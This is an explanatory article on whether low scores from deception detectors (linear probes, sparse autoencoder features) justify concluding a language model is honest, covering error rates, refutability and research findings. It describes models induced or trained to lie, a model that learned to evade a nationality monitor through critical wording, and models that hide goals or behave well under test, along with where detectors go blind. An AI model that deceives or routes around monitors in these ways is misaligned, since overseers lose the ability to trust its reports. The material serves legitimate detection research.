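# Testing for the absence of deception in a model's internals

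## What a deception detector reads and what "no signal" means

Deception detection from internals is AI safety research that looks for signs of deception in the numbers inside a language model, and not only in its words. Researchers use a detector, which is any procedure that turns those numbers into a score, where a high score suggests deception. Most of the research is about whether detectors catch deception that is present. Testing for absence means determining whether mostly low scores on a body of text justify concluding that the model was deceiving no one.

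*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) observes that many researchers hope to detect deception from a model's internals because a competent deceiver behaves much like an honest model. A safety argument might rely on showing, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has some particular goal, an example given in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Evidence for such a claim would have to come largely from reports that a detector found no more deception signal than honest text produces. Judging such a report requires some knowledge of how the detector works.

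### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists at that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats the process.

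Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Most detectors use the activations from the residual stream at one layer and one token, a list of *d* numbers usually written *h*. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per list computes 300 million of these activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them unlabelled. A single activation usually doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Much current work therefore assumes, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), that recognisable concepts correspond to weighted combinations of many activations, which are directions in the *d*-dimensional space containing *h*.

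### From labelled examples to a flag

If a model represents deception as a direction in its activations, researchers can look for that direction with labelled examples. They use the examples to train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Smith and colleagues call probes the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives two reasons: probes take little compute and require no change to the model. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential method in 2025, which Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt.

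The recipe starts from a collection of true and false statements of fact. In front of a statement the researchers put an instruction, either to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words off the statement, run the model over what remains, and record *h* at the last five tokens at one chosen layer. Each recorded *h* gets the label "honest" or "deceptive". Training then finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, such that the score

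*w·h* + *b*

tends to be high on the deceptive examples and low on the honest ones. The product *w·h* means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. With three activations in place of several thousand, let *h* be (0.4, 0.1, 1.0), *w* be (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* be −0.6. The score is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.6. Logistic regression, the commonest way of finding *w* and *b*, also converts the score into a probability (here about 0.65), but the conversion leaves the order of the scores unchanged. What the score measures is how far *h* lies along the direction *w*. Activity at right angles to *w* does not move it at all, however much of it there is.

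The probe gives one score per token. To get a single score for the transcript, an auditor averages these over the tokens of the model's reply, leaving out any written reasoning that precedes it. A transcript is flagged if its score is above a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, score above it.

The threshold is as much a part of the detector as *w* is. Cooney and colleagues found that the code released by Goldowsky-Dill's group set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across all the calibration replies, although the detector was meant to judge the average score over a whole reply. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive transcripts caught in one roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%.

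Cooney and colleagues also ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and train a probe on *h* at the token where it answers yes or no. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses, among others, a small neural network that takes in six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange at once. These probes are far more flexible than a single direction *w*, but each still produces a score that is compared with a threshold.

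### Features without examples

A probe finds what its training examples taught it to find. Sparse autoencoders approach the activations without any examples of deception. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network whose task is to copy *h* by way of a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), slightly simplified, it computes

*z* = *f*(*Eh* + *a*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

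where *E* (the encoder) and *D* (the decoder) are tables of weights, *a* and *c* are constants, *f* is a function that leaves few entries of *z* above zero, and *ĥ* is the copy. Training adjusts all of these to make *ĥ* resemble *h*. The list *z* has to be long because models appear to represent more concepts than *h* has dimensions, packing them on top of one another; the hope is that *z* unpacks them. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in the space of *h*, given by a column of *D*. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

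The autoencoder's features come without labels, so, as *SAGE* (2025) puts it, their meaning must be inferred after the fact. Because there are millions of features, other language models do this work. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the autoencoder runs over ten million tokens of ordinary text. A language model then reads 40 snippets on which a given feature was active and writes a short label. Another model uses the label to predict which snippets in a mixed set activate the feature, and the label's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

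One can then search the labels for words such as "deception" and watch the matching features, as developers do. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools of its alignment assessment, and TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports signals named "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" in a later model.

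The labels are guesses, and some are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, and the feature instead responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A high score is only weak evidence that a label is right, because it is possible to score well without the label. In a common scoring method, the scorer sees snippets with certain tokens marked and must judge from the label whether the marks are in the right places. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a simple rule that uses only the marks. On 500 features of the small model GPT-2, the rule scored 0.979, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while language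 models that had the label scored 0.838.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B lied about its faction in a game. Turning autoencoder features with deception-related labels up and down, including one called "tactical deception and misdirection methods", did not stop the lying, although the same treatment of a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The paper suggests that either the labels were wrong or the autoencoder had not captured whatever produces the lies. The features might still work as detectors, since a feature could activate as a by-product of lying without causing it. But a label alone is not good evidence that a feature tracks deception, and if the feature doesn't track it, its inactivity is little evidence that the model is being honest.

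*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions the "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model would not deceive. A search through machine-written feature labels is much less ambitious and cannot prove that deception is absent.

### Deception, falsehood and error

"Deception" covers cases that a detector may respond to quite differently. Suppose a parcel will arrive on 9 May and a shop's chatbot tells the customer 2 May. If the chatbot had an out-of-date timetable, it made an error. If its records showed the correct date, it stated a knowing falsehood, whatever the reason. For example, the customer might have asked it to play an incompetent shop assistant. If it said 2 May so that the customer would not cancel the order, it engaged in strategic deception, which means trying to cause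 a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Smith and colleagues add the word "systematically" to this definition. The word matters for cases such as one they discuss, in which a model is trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. That model has probably learned a reflex rather than an aim of making Alice believe something.

Both of the more serious cases involve the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues use "belief" pragmatically: a model has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this idea to give a working definition of a knowing falsehood. A transcript contains one if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement *s* while the model believes not-*s*, given everything that came before the reply. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief: the context plainly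 establishes it, as the shop's records do; the model affirms it once they remove any pressure to say otherwise; or the model has learned its training material so well that it must have absorbed it. On this definition, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, as when a chatbot wrongly believes the parcel is lost but says it is on its way.

Strategic deception doesn't require falsehoods. Our chatbot might truthfully say that the parcel has left the warehouse and not mention the delivery date. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this strategic omission and gives the example of models that conceal their preferences in a negotiation. Smith and colleagues suggest that a good enough detector of knowing falsehoods would also catch strategic deceivers, since deception requires the ability to state falsehoods. But the detector would miss the warehouse reply, because the reply is true. The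 follow-up questions they also propose would help, since a chatbot that has to answer "do you know the delivery date?" must either admit that it does or state a falsehood. If nobody asks, the detector still misses the omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues state explicitly that misleading truths and deceptive intent are not their target.

Most probes are trained on knowing falsehoods, often ones the model was instructed to tell. Goldowsky-Dill's recipe uses statements of fact of this kind. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) uses arguments that models generated for right and wrong answers to factual questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a much larger and more varied collection of 163,016 transcripts, but every deceptive transcript in it still contradicts something established by the context or common knowledge. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a model that lies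 because a prompt told it to is deceiving anyone or just following instructions. The absence of a signal is therefore evidence mainly about knowing falsehoods, and about strategic deception only to the extent that the two look alike inside the model.

### Counting the errors

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and the standard measures keep them apart. Imagine a test on 1,200 transcripts whose true nature the testers know:

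| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest transcripts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector flags (120 out of 200, or 60%). The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that it flags (10 out of 1,000, or 1%).

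Plain accuracy would be 1,110 out of 1,200, or 92.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 83% on the same test. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight by averaging the share of each classified correctly. Here it is the average of 60% and 99%, or 0.795. A detector that never flags anything gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Unlike the figures above, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The test above contains 200,000 such pairs, so if the deceptive transcript scores higher in 180,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Chance is again 0.5, and a value below that means honest text tends to get the higher scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an AUROC of 0.374. A detector with a respectable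 AUROC can still be nearly useless at a given threshold. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tried on models trained to lie had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. An auditor who reports "no signal" has used a threshold, and so needs to know the detector's sensitivity at that threshold.

### Why "no signal" is never silence

A detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 30 of 3,000 transcripts from a perfectly honest model. If the transcripts are independent of one another, the number will mostly fall between 19 and 41, and the chance of no flags at all is about one in twelve trillion. An auditor who reports no flags has therefore learned that the threshold is not where it was supposed to be, but very little about the model.

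The number of false flags also depends on whether the 1% applies to tokens or transcripts. If it applies to tokens, and each transcript has 500 of them, honest text will produce about 15,000 flagged tokens, scattered over a large part of the transcripts. Sparse autoencoder features also produce false flags. A single feature is at zero most of the time, which looks like no signal, but if the auditor sets the threshold at a level of activity that honest text exceeds in 1% of transcripts, honest text will again produce 30 flags.

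A report of "no signal" therefore has two possible meanings, neither of which is that the detector flagged nothing. The first is that reviewers read every flagged transcript and confirmed deception in none. The reviewers are then part of the detector, and any deception they fail to recognize counts toward its miss rate. Sometimes the transcripts give them little evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that deny the same hidden goal in the same way, one honestly and the other falsely, so reviewers can't tell them apart from the transcripts alone.

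The report can also mean that flags were no more common than on honest text. Checking this doesn't require anyone to read the transcripts, but comparing totals can miss a small number of deceptions. If the detector caught six real deceptions among the 3,000 transcripts, the expected total would rise from about 30 to about 36, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison also needs the right baseline. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies to everyday instructions may flag 3% of honest long technical sessions, in which case an honest model would produce about 90 flags. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into false positives of this sort on long agent transcripts until they made their follow-up question more specific, and they name false positives as a likely obstacle to real use. Setting the threshold on honest text similar to the text under audit would address this, but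 the most similar text comes from the model under audit, and the auditor can't assume that text is honest.

Suppose an auditor collects 3,000 transcripts of one model's work and runs a linear probe that gives each transcript a single score. She sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and has checked that this rate holds on honest transcripts of the same type. The probe flags about 30 transcripts. Reviewers read all of them, along with any other evidence they can get, and confirm no deception. Her finding is negative in both senses, and she has to decide what to report.

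## Stating the claim of absence so that it can be refuted

The auditor who examined 3,000 transcripts with one probe needs a narrow claim that her evidence could support and that somebody else could show to be wrong. The claim that her model deceives no one is too broad, because it covers every conversation the model could ever have.

### One example against a finite search

"No state of this model contains a deceptive computation" is a universal statement. A state here is the model's internal activity on one particular input, at any token and any layer. A single example of a deceptive computation would refute the statement, but no finite collection of honest states proves it, because an example may lie among the states that nobody has examined. For the same reason, failing to find an example doesn't refute the exact denial, "Some state of this model contains a deceptive computation", which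 is an existential statement that a single example would prove.

Karl Popper emphasized this asymmetry in his first major book on science, published in 1935. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he objected to counting "unicorns exist" as a scientific claim, since failing to see a unicorn in one place never rules out unicorns somewhere else. Nobody can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan would refute it, and Popper held that being refutable in this way makes a claim scientific. He also noted that one can rewrite a law of nature as a denial that something exists. For example, the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine".

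"No state contains a deceptive computation" has the same form as the law of conservation of energy. Nobody can prove either one, but that is no reason to dismiss them. Physicists rely on conservation of energy because it has survived many serious attempts to refute it. A claim of absence about a model could earn trust in the same way, as long as the person making it can say in advance what observation would refute it.

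The asymmetry weakens when the claim covers few enough cases to check them all. "None of these 3,000 transcripts contains a knowing falsehood" is also universal in form, but a reader could go through all 3,000. A model with a limit on input length also accepts a finite number of inputs, but far too many for anyone to run more than a tiny fraction of them. In practice, a claim about all of a model's states, like a claim about all swans, can be refuted by one counterexample but can't be confirmed by checking every case.

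### When an example counts

An observer can see a black swan directly, but an auditor has to infer a deceptive computation from a score above a threshold, and that score may be wrong.

Popper faced a general version of this problem. If astronomers' measurements of Mercury's orbit disagree with a theory's prediction, the theory may be false, or one of their many assumptions about their instruments may be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers can test for a suspected measurement error, but Popper thought that this could not settle the matter for good, because each test rests on further assumptions that a critic can question. At some point the investigators have to agree to accept an observation.

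A single flag from a deception detector does not refute the claim that a model never deceives, because most flags can be false positives when deception is rare. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a model deceives someone in one of every 1,000 transcripts. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 60 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 60 of the 1,059 flags, about 6%, are real examples of deception.

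A lack of flags is also inconclusive, since the same detector misses 40 deceptive transcripts. Even if an auditor could run it on every state the model can be in and got no more flags than honest text produces, she would not have proved the universal claim. The model might still have deceptive states that the detector misses, or too few deceptive states to noticeably raise the number of flags.

Both claims depend on error rates, but errors weaken the claim of absence more. A flag identifies a particular transcript that reviewers can check. They can compare the chatbot's reply with the shop's records, or ask the model the same question again without whatever pressure led it to lie. If these checks agree, the example becomes hard to dispute. When the detector flags nothing, reviewers have no particular transcript to check. The auditor can judge how strongly the lack of flags supports absence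 only by learning, on other material, how often the detector misses deception.

### Equal scores, different activations

Because a probe turns many numbers into one, its reading can lose distinctions between inputs that no later calculation can recover. Establishing this limit requires no experiment. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives it from a general account of what an observer can tell apart. The account partitions all possible inputs into classes, with two inputs *s* and *s′* in the same class when the observer's reading *P* is the same for both, that is, when *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*). Anything the observer calculates from the reading must then also be the same for both. If *f*(*s*) = *g*(*P*(*s*)) for some calculation *g*, then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*) implies *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s′*).

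A probe's reading is the score *p*(*h*) that it calculates from the activations *h*. If two inputs get different scores, their activations must differ, since a fixed calculation can't give two scores for the same *h*. If they get the same score, their activations may still differ. Mahran concludes that a probe can certify the presence of a distinction in the model, but can certify its absence only where the probe preserves all the information in the activations it reads.

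The small linear probe worked through earlier, with weights *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant *b* = −0.6, shows how much gets lost. Compare the vector it scored there with a second one:

*h*₁ = (0.4, 0.1, 1.0), with score 0.6

*h*₂ = (1.4, 2.1, 1.0), with score 2.8 − 2.1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.6

The two vectors are far apart, but the difference between them, (1, 2, 0), is perpendicular to *w*: 2×1 − 1×2 + 0.5×0 = 0. They therefore have the same projection on *w*, and the probe gives them the same score. It gives that score to every point on the plane through them perpendicular to *w*. If *h* has 5,000 numbers, it can move in 4,999 independent directions without changing the score.

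A second probe with weights (0, 1, 0) and no constant would separate *h*₁ from *h*₂, giving them scores of 0.1 and 2.1. Mahran compares combining observers to laying one grid over another, because two inputs stay in the same class only if every observer gives them the same result. The two probes still can't distinguish *h*₁ from the vector (1.4, 0.1, −3.0). Adding a third probe with a suitably different direction would tell apart all vectors of three numbers, and 5,000 such probes would do the same for vectors of 5,000 numbers. The auditor would then have lost no information, but only because she had rewritten *h* as another list of 5,000 numbers, and she still wouldn't know which lists indicate deception.

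The result need not undermine deception probes, because a probe's score can lose some information about the activations and still keep the information about deception. Suppose *h*₁ comes from an honest reply about parcels and *h*₂ from an honest reply about football. The probe should give them the same score, since a detector that reacted to the topic would be a worse detector. Equal scores are a problem only if one reply is honest and the other deceptive. Let *D*(*h*) be 1 when the activations are deceptive and 0 when they are honest. If *D* depends on *h* only through *w·h*, then no deceptive vector shares a score with an honest one, and the score keeps all the information about deception. Mahran's theorem does not establish whether any actual probe meets this condition.

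Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are also limited evidence that deception is present. They prove that two activation vectors differ, but the vectors could differ because one text is about parcels and the other is about football.

There is also a gap between the theorem and practice. Two raw scores rarely coincide exactly, so strictly speaking a probe separates nearly every pair of transcripts. But an auditor who reports "no signal" is using the flag, which sorts transcripts into just two classes. In the imaginary test on 1,200 transcripts, 200 of them deceptive, the detector left 1,070 unflagged, including 80 deceptive ones. It therefore loses information about deception, and the miss rate measures how much. The theorem shows that a low score doesn't logically imply "no deception", but the risk of making that inference in a particular case has to be measured.

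### Four claims of absence

After one and the same test, people might assert any of the following, in order of how much they would be asserting about the model:

1. This detector stayed at background on these transcripts.
2. A named kind of deception occurs in fewer than a stated share of a named set of situations.
3. No kind of deception occurs in those situations.
4. No deceptive computation occurs in any state.

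If no state contains a deceptive computation, then no deception occurs in the named situations, and the rate of deception there is below any threshold the auditor sets. The claim about the detector is independent of these claims, because it can be true when the detector misses a model's deception and false when the detector reacts to something harmless in an honest model.

Our auditor can already claim that her detector stayed at background, since it produced about 30 flags, no more than honest text would. Anyone with the model, the probe and the transcripts can test this by running the probe again. If they got 60 flags, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since an honest model would produce that many less than once in 100,000 such tests. They might also find that she had set the threshold wrongly, as Cooney and colleagues found in the code for an earlier probe. Her finding also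 rests on reviewers who read every flagged transcript and found no lies, so showing that one of these contained a lie would refute that part of it. A lie in an unflagged transcript would not refute the claim, which makes it safe to assert but of limited interest to someone who wants to know about the model.

A claim about the share of situations in which a model deceives is a claim about the model. A usable version might read: "In delivery enquiries that this version of the chatbot handled in September, fewer than one conversation in 200 contained a knowing falsehood." To assert it, the auditor must have drawn her transcripts at random from those enquiries, and she must know how often her detector misses this kind of falsehood. The claim allows for some falsehoods, so one confirmed case doesn't refute it. But suppose that reviewers examine another 2,000 randomly chosen conversations from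 the same enquiries and confirm 25 knowing falsehoods. If the claim were true, they would find fewer than 10 on average, and 25 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 such reviews. Because chance could still produce such a count, the auditor should state beforehand what count she would accept as a refutation.

She should also state beforehand what counts as a knowing falsehood. A developer faced with the 25 cases might reply that the model was mistaken in all of them. Popper rejected replies that rescue a claim without leading to a new prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his test with Uranus. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. This was legitimate because they could calculate where that planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

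The explanation "The chatbot had an out-of-date timetable" leads to two predictions that reviewers can check. The old timetable should be in the records that the chatbot consulted, and the chatbot should give the same wrong date when nobody has a reason to want it. The explanation "The chatbot didn't really believe anything else" would explain away any falsehood unless it came with a way to tell what the chatbot believed. The auditor can prevent this by stating in her claim which evidence of belief she will accept, such as the three kinds that Hollinsworth's group allows.

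A single confirmed case of deception would refute the claim that no deception of any kind occurs in the September enquiries. Even a true but misleading reply, like the one about the warehouse, would count.

To get this far, the auditor would have to bring the share down to zero and extend the claim from one kind of deception to all kinds. More transcripts might let her claim one in 2,000 instead of one in 200, but she could claim zero only if she examined every conversation with a detector that misses nothing. More transcripts would not help her extend the claim to other kinds of deception, because if her detector cannot detect some kind, it will miss it however many transcripts she checks. She would need a complete list of the forms that deception can take and a working detector for each.

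The claim that no deceptive computation occurs in any state covers inputs that nobody would type except to test the model, and internal activity that never shows in a reply. A single prompt, however artificial, is enough to refute it. If knowingly stating a falsehood counts as deception, the claim is false of ordinary models. Cooney and colleagues gave 31 models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then used other instructions to induce it to lie about the answers. They caution that some of their roleplaying prompts may have led a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, but one genuine lie from each model would be enough to refute the claim for that model.

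A defender of the claim could narrow it to computations aimed at deceiving the model's own operators. That is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to say what would refute it. A model that summarises a spy novel has to represent deception to follow the plot, but it deceives no one. Unless the defender specifies which internal activity would count as deceiving rather than processing text about deceit, no observation of the activations could refute the claim. Popper objected to Freud's psychoanalysis on similar grounds. It could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who rescues one equally well, so no behaviour could count against it.

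### Nanda's objection about proving a negative

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside models. In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of the paper by Smith and colleagues, bluntly criticised an argument for it that he had once accepted. The argument was that a capable deceiver would find its internal activity much harder to fake than its behaviour, so highly reliable safeguards will have to come from looking inside.

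Nanda objects that interpretability can give evidence for or against particular hypotheses, but rigorously proving that a model has no circuits for deception would require knowing that none had been overlooked. He asks whether a researcher would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to know this, and thinks current methods fall far short of the certainty that a high-stakes decision requires. The tools also miss parts of the model. For example, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their tidier structure. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we learn little from failing to show it.

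One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. They would then not have to prove that the rest was harmless. Another participant in the discussion agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. Also, a feature that seems understood because it has a sensible label may carry further information in its exact values, and a model rebuilt from such features would keep that information.

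Nanda describes the case for relying on interpretability alone as an "isolated demand for rigor", because its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that their own methods also fail. Behavioural tests can't prove the absence of deception either, since a model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. If every method has this problem, it isn't a reason to prefer one of them, and Nanda doesn't conclude that researchers should stop looking inside models.

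Nanda recommends combining methods that fail in different places. Suppose a probe misses 40% of lies, and a second model that reads the tested model's written reasoning also misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 16% of lies escape both methods, but if both miss the same lies, 40% still escape. Probes belong in this combination. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

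His objection defeats the claim that no state contains a deceptive computation, and nearly defeats the claim that no kind of deception occurs in a set of situations. It has less force against a claim about a share. When a detector doesn't fire, that is little evidence of absence if nobody knows what the detector misses. But if somebody has shown that it catches 60% of a certain kind of lie in a certain kind of conversation, its not firing in such conversations is evidence, and one can calculate how strong that evidence is. Nanda's expectations fit this division fairly well. He would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence about unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, but he thinks something like that may be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

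### The weak hope and the strong hope

How strong a claim of absence needs to be depends on how it will be used. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish two ambitions for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among many. It needs only moderate accuracy, and is acceptable even if it responds to something that often accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general. Under the "strong hope", a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest.

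Their argument for settling for the weak hope is that harmful behaviour is what needs preventing, whatever the model believes at the time. Their argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals in many contexts to pursue a coherent plan without being caught. A single dangerous action might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more dangerous actions.

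Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control, and it answers no. The answer is a knowing falsehood exactly when the model believes it has the goal, so if the auditor can show that the answer was not a knowing falsehood, the model does not believe it has the goal. The model could still have the goal, since, as Cooney and colleagues note, one could probably train a model to have a harmful goal without making it aware enough of the goal to report it.

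This use of a detector depends entirely on judging one answer correctly. A low rate of lying across thousands of conversations doesn't help much, because a model that lies in one conversation out of 1,000 may lie in the one where somebody asks about its goals. The auditor needs to know how often the detector would miss a lie about the model's goals.

Cooney and colleagues diagram the full argument needed to support a 95% claim about what the model believes, including the intermediate claims, evidence and assumptions. The argument rests on a measured miss rate and on assumptions about how well that rate carries over to real use. They identify several places where the argument is currently weak.

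Measuring a lie detector's miss rate involves a circularity. Researchers need replies that they know to be lies, which requires some way to tell what the model believes regardless of what it states, and that is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that at least one method has exposed. If lies that no method exposes are also harder for the detector under test, the measured miss rate will be too low. It may also be too low if the model recognises that a lie detector is being tested and lies more clumsily than it otherwise would. A research team with limited computing power may also be unable to make its test models as hard to catch as a leading commercial model might become through its training.

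They judge the strong hope far out of reach with current methods and the weak hope plausible. Even on prompt-induced lies, and after a great deal of tuning, the best single-layer detector that did not read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on the large model GLM 5.1. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed about 17% of the lies. Such detectors did considerably worse on models that had been trained to lie, which are closer to the cases that worry people.

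## Choosing which internal forms of deception to look for

A detector's miss rate applies only to the kind of deception used to measure it. A probe that catches 60% of the lies a model tells when instructed to lie may catch far fewer of the lies it tells for other reasons, because the model may produce the two kinds differently. An alternative representation is an internal form of deception other than the one a detector was built to find. If a model uses one, the detector's output can stay at its background level while the model deceives people.

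### How a model might produce deception

Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can work on cases unlike its training examples only if some mechanism inside the model recurs whenever it deceives. They compare this to interrogation, which works to the extent that lying puts people under stress, although a person can lie without stress. They describe four cases that differ in how much a model's deceptions have in common.

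A model that writes down what it intends is the easiest to catch. Smith and colleagues thought in late 2025 that existing models mostly did this, since they struggled to carry out a complicated deception without reasoning about it in writing first. If the delivery chatbot wrote "she will cancel if I say 9 May" before telling the customer 2 May, an auditor could catch it without looking at any activations. The auditor would also have some reason to trust a clean record, because a model that needs written reasoning to manage a plan probably has no plan if it has written nothing. That reason is weaker for a simple lie such as giving a wrong date, which takes very little planning and so may not require written reasoning.

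The most convenient feature to probe for would be one that has to activate whenever the model deceives, whether it causes the deception or only accompanies it. A feature that separates false statements from true ones, whoever makes them, would help. It would be active when the chatbot gives the false date, 2 May, and inactive when it gives the true date, 9 May. Smith and colleagues don't expect simple kinds of deception to share such a feature. They think each kind probably has its own mechanism.

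One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned this each time, or it may have learned the wording as a habit, without representing the reason for it. Smith and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Our chatbot could pick up a similar habit of naming early dates if its training rewarded orders that customers didn't cancel. A detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception might not respond to such a habit at all.

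Lies stored in a lookup table are much harder for a detector to find. Suppose a table holds a model's reply to every possible question, and each reply is found by converting the question into a scrambled number that gives its location. Some of the replies are lies by any outside standard. A classifier trained on the scrambled numbers for a thousand of these lies would be no better at recognising the next one, because the numbers have no pattern to learn. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Nobody could build one to replace a modern language model, since the table would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Smith and colleagues think a system could be partly like this. One example might be a chatbot that had memorised a few hundred replies about delivery dates. An auditor who knew the right dates could still catch it.

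Their last case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent who notices this pattern can use it to prepare. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. Similarly, a model that compared many possible replies by their consequences might often choose misleading ones without any component that represents misleading somebody. Smith and colleagues consider this exact mechanism unlikely in language models, but they see some similarity to models that would reason at length in their activations instead of in words.

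If different kinds of deception share a feature, an auditor could check whether that feature is absent. With the table and the chess program, she has no such feature to check for and would have to compare what the model says with what she knows from other sources. She can't tell which case she faces from a probe's success on one kind of lie, so she needs to know how well it works on several.

### One direction or several

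Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four hypotheses about the form of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The first was that deception lies along a single direction in the activations. The second was that it occupies a subspace, with different kinds of deception along different directions. The third was that it occupies a cone, which is like a subspace but one-sided, so moving along a direction indicates deception but moving the opposite way does not. The fourth was that probes detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, rather than deception. Kumar fixed each hypothesis's predictions before collecting data.

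The data consisted of three sets of 2,000 replies, half of them honest. In the facts set, the model answered factual questions under an instruction to be honest or to lie. In the roleplay set, it played characters who deceive. In the belief set, from the MASK benchmark, its deceptive statements contradicted an estimate of what it believed. Kumar trained probes on the activations at the last token of each reply. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out replies from the set it was trained on.

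The results did not support the entropy hypothesis, which predicted a correlation above 0.8 between entropy and the probe's score. The largest correlation Kumar found was 0.454. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could explain lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

To test whether models represent deception along a single direction, Kumar used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A probe that received only the first component had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With five components the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99, and with ten it was at least 0.97. Kumar concludes that these results decisively rule out a single direction.

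They actually support a weaker conclusion. If the components have directions *u*₁ to *u*₅ and the probe gives them weights *a*₁ to *a*₅, its score (apart from a constant) is

*a*₁(*u*₁·*h*) + … + *a*₅(*u*₅·*h*) = (*a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*₅*u*₅)·*h*

The expression in brackets on the right is a single direction. Kumar's ordinary linear probes also use a single direction, and they scored at least 0.998 on the facts set, so one direction is enough within one set. The low scores show only that it isn't the direction of greatest variation, so a researcher who looked for deception among the biggest differences between replies could easily miss it.

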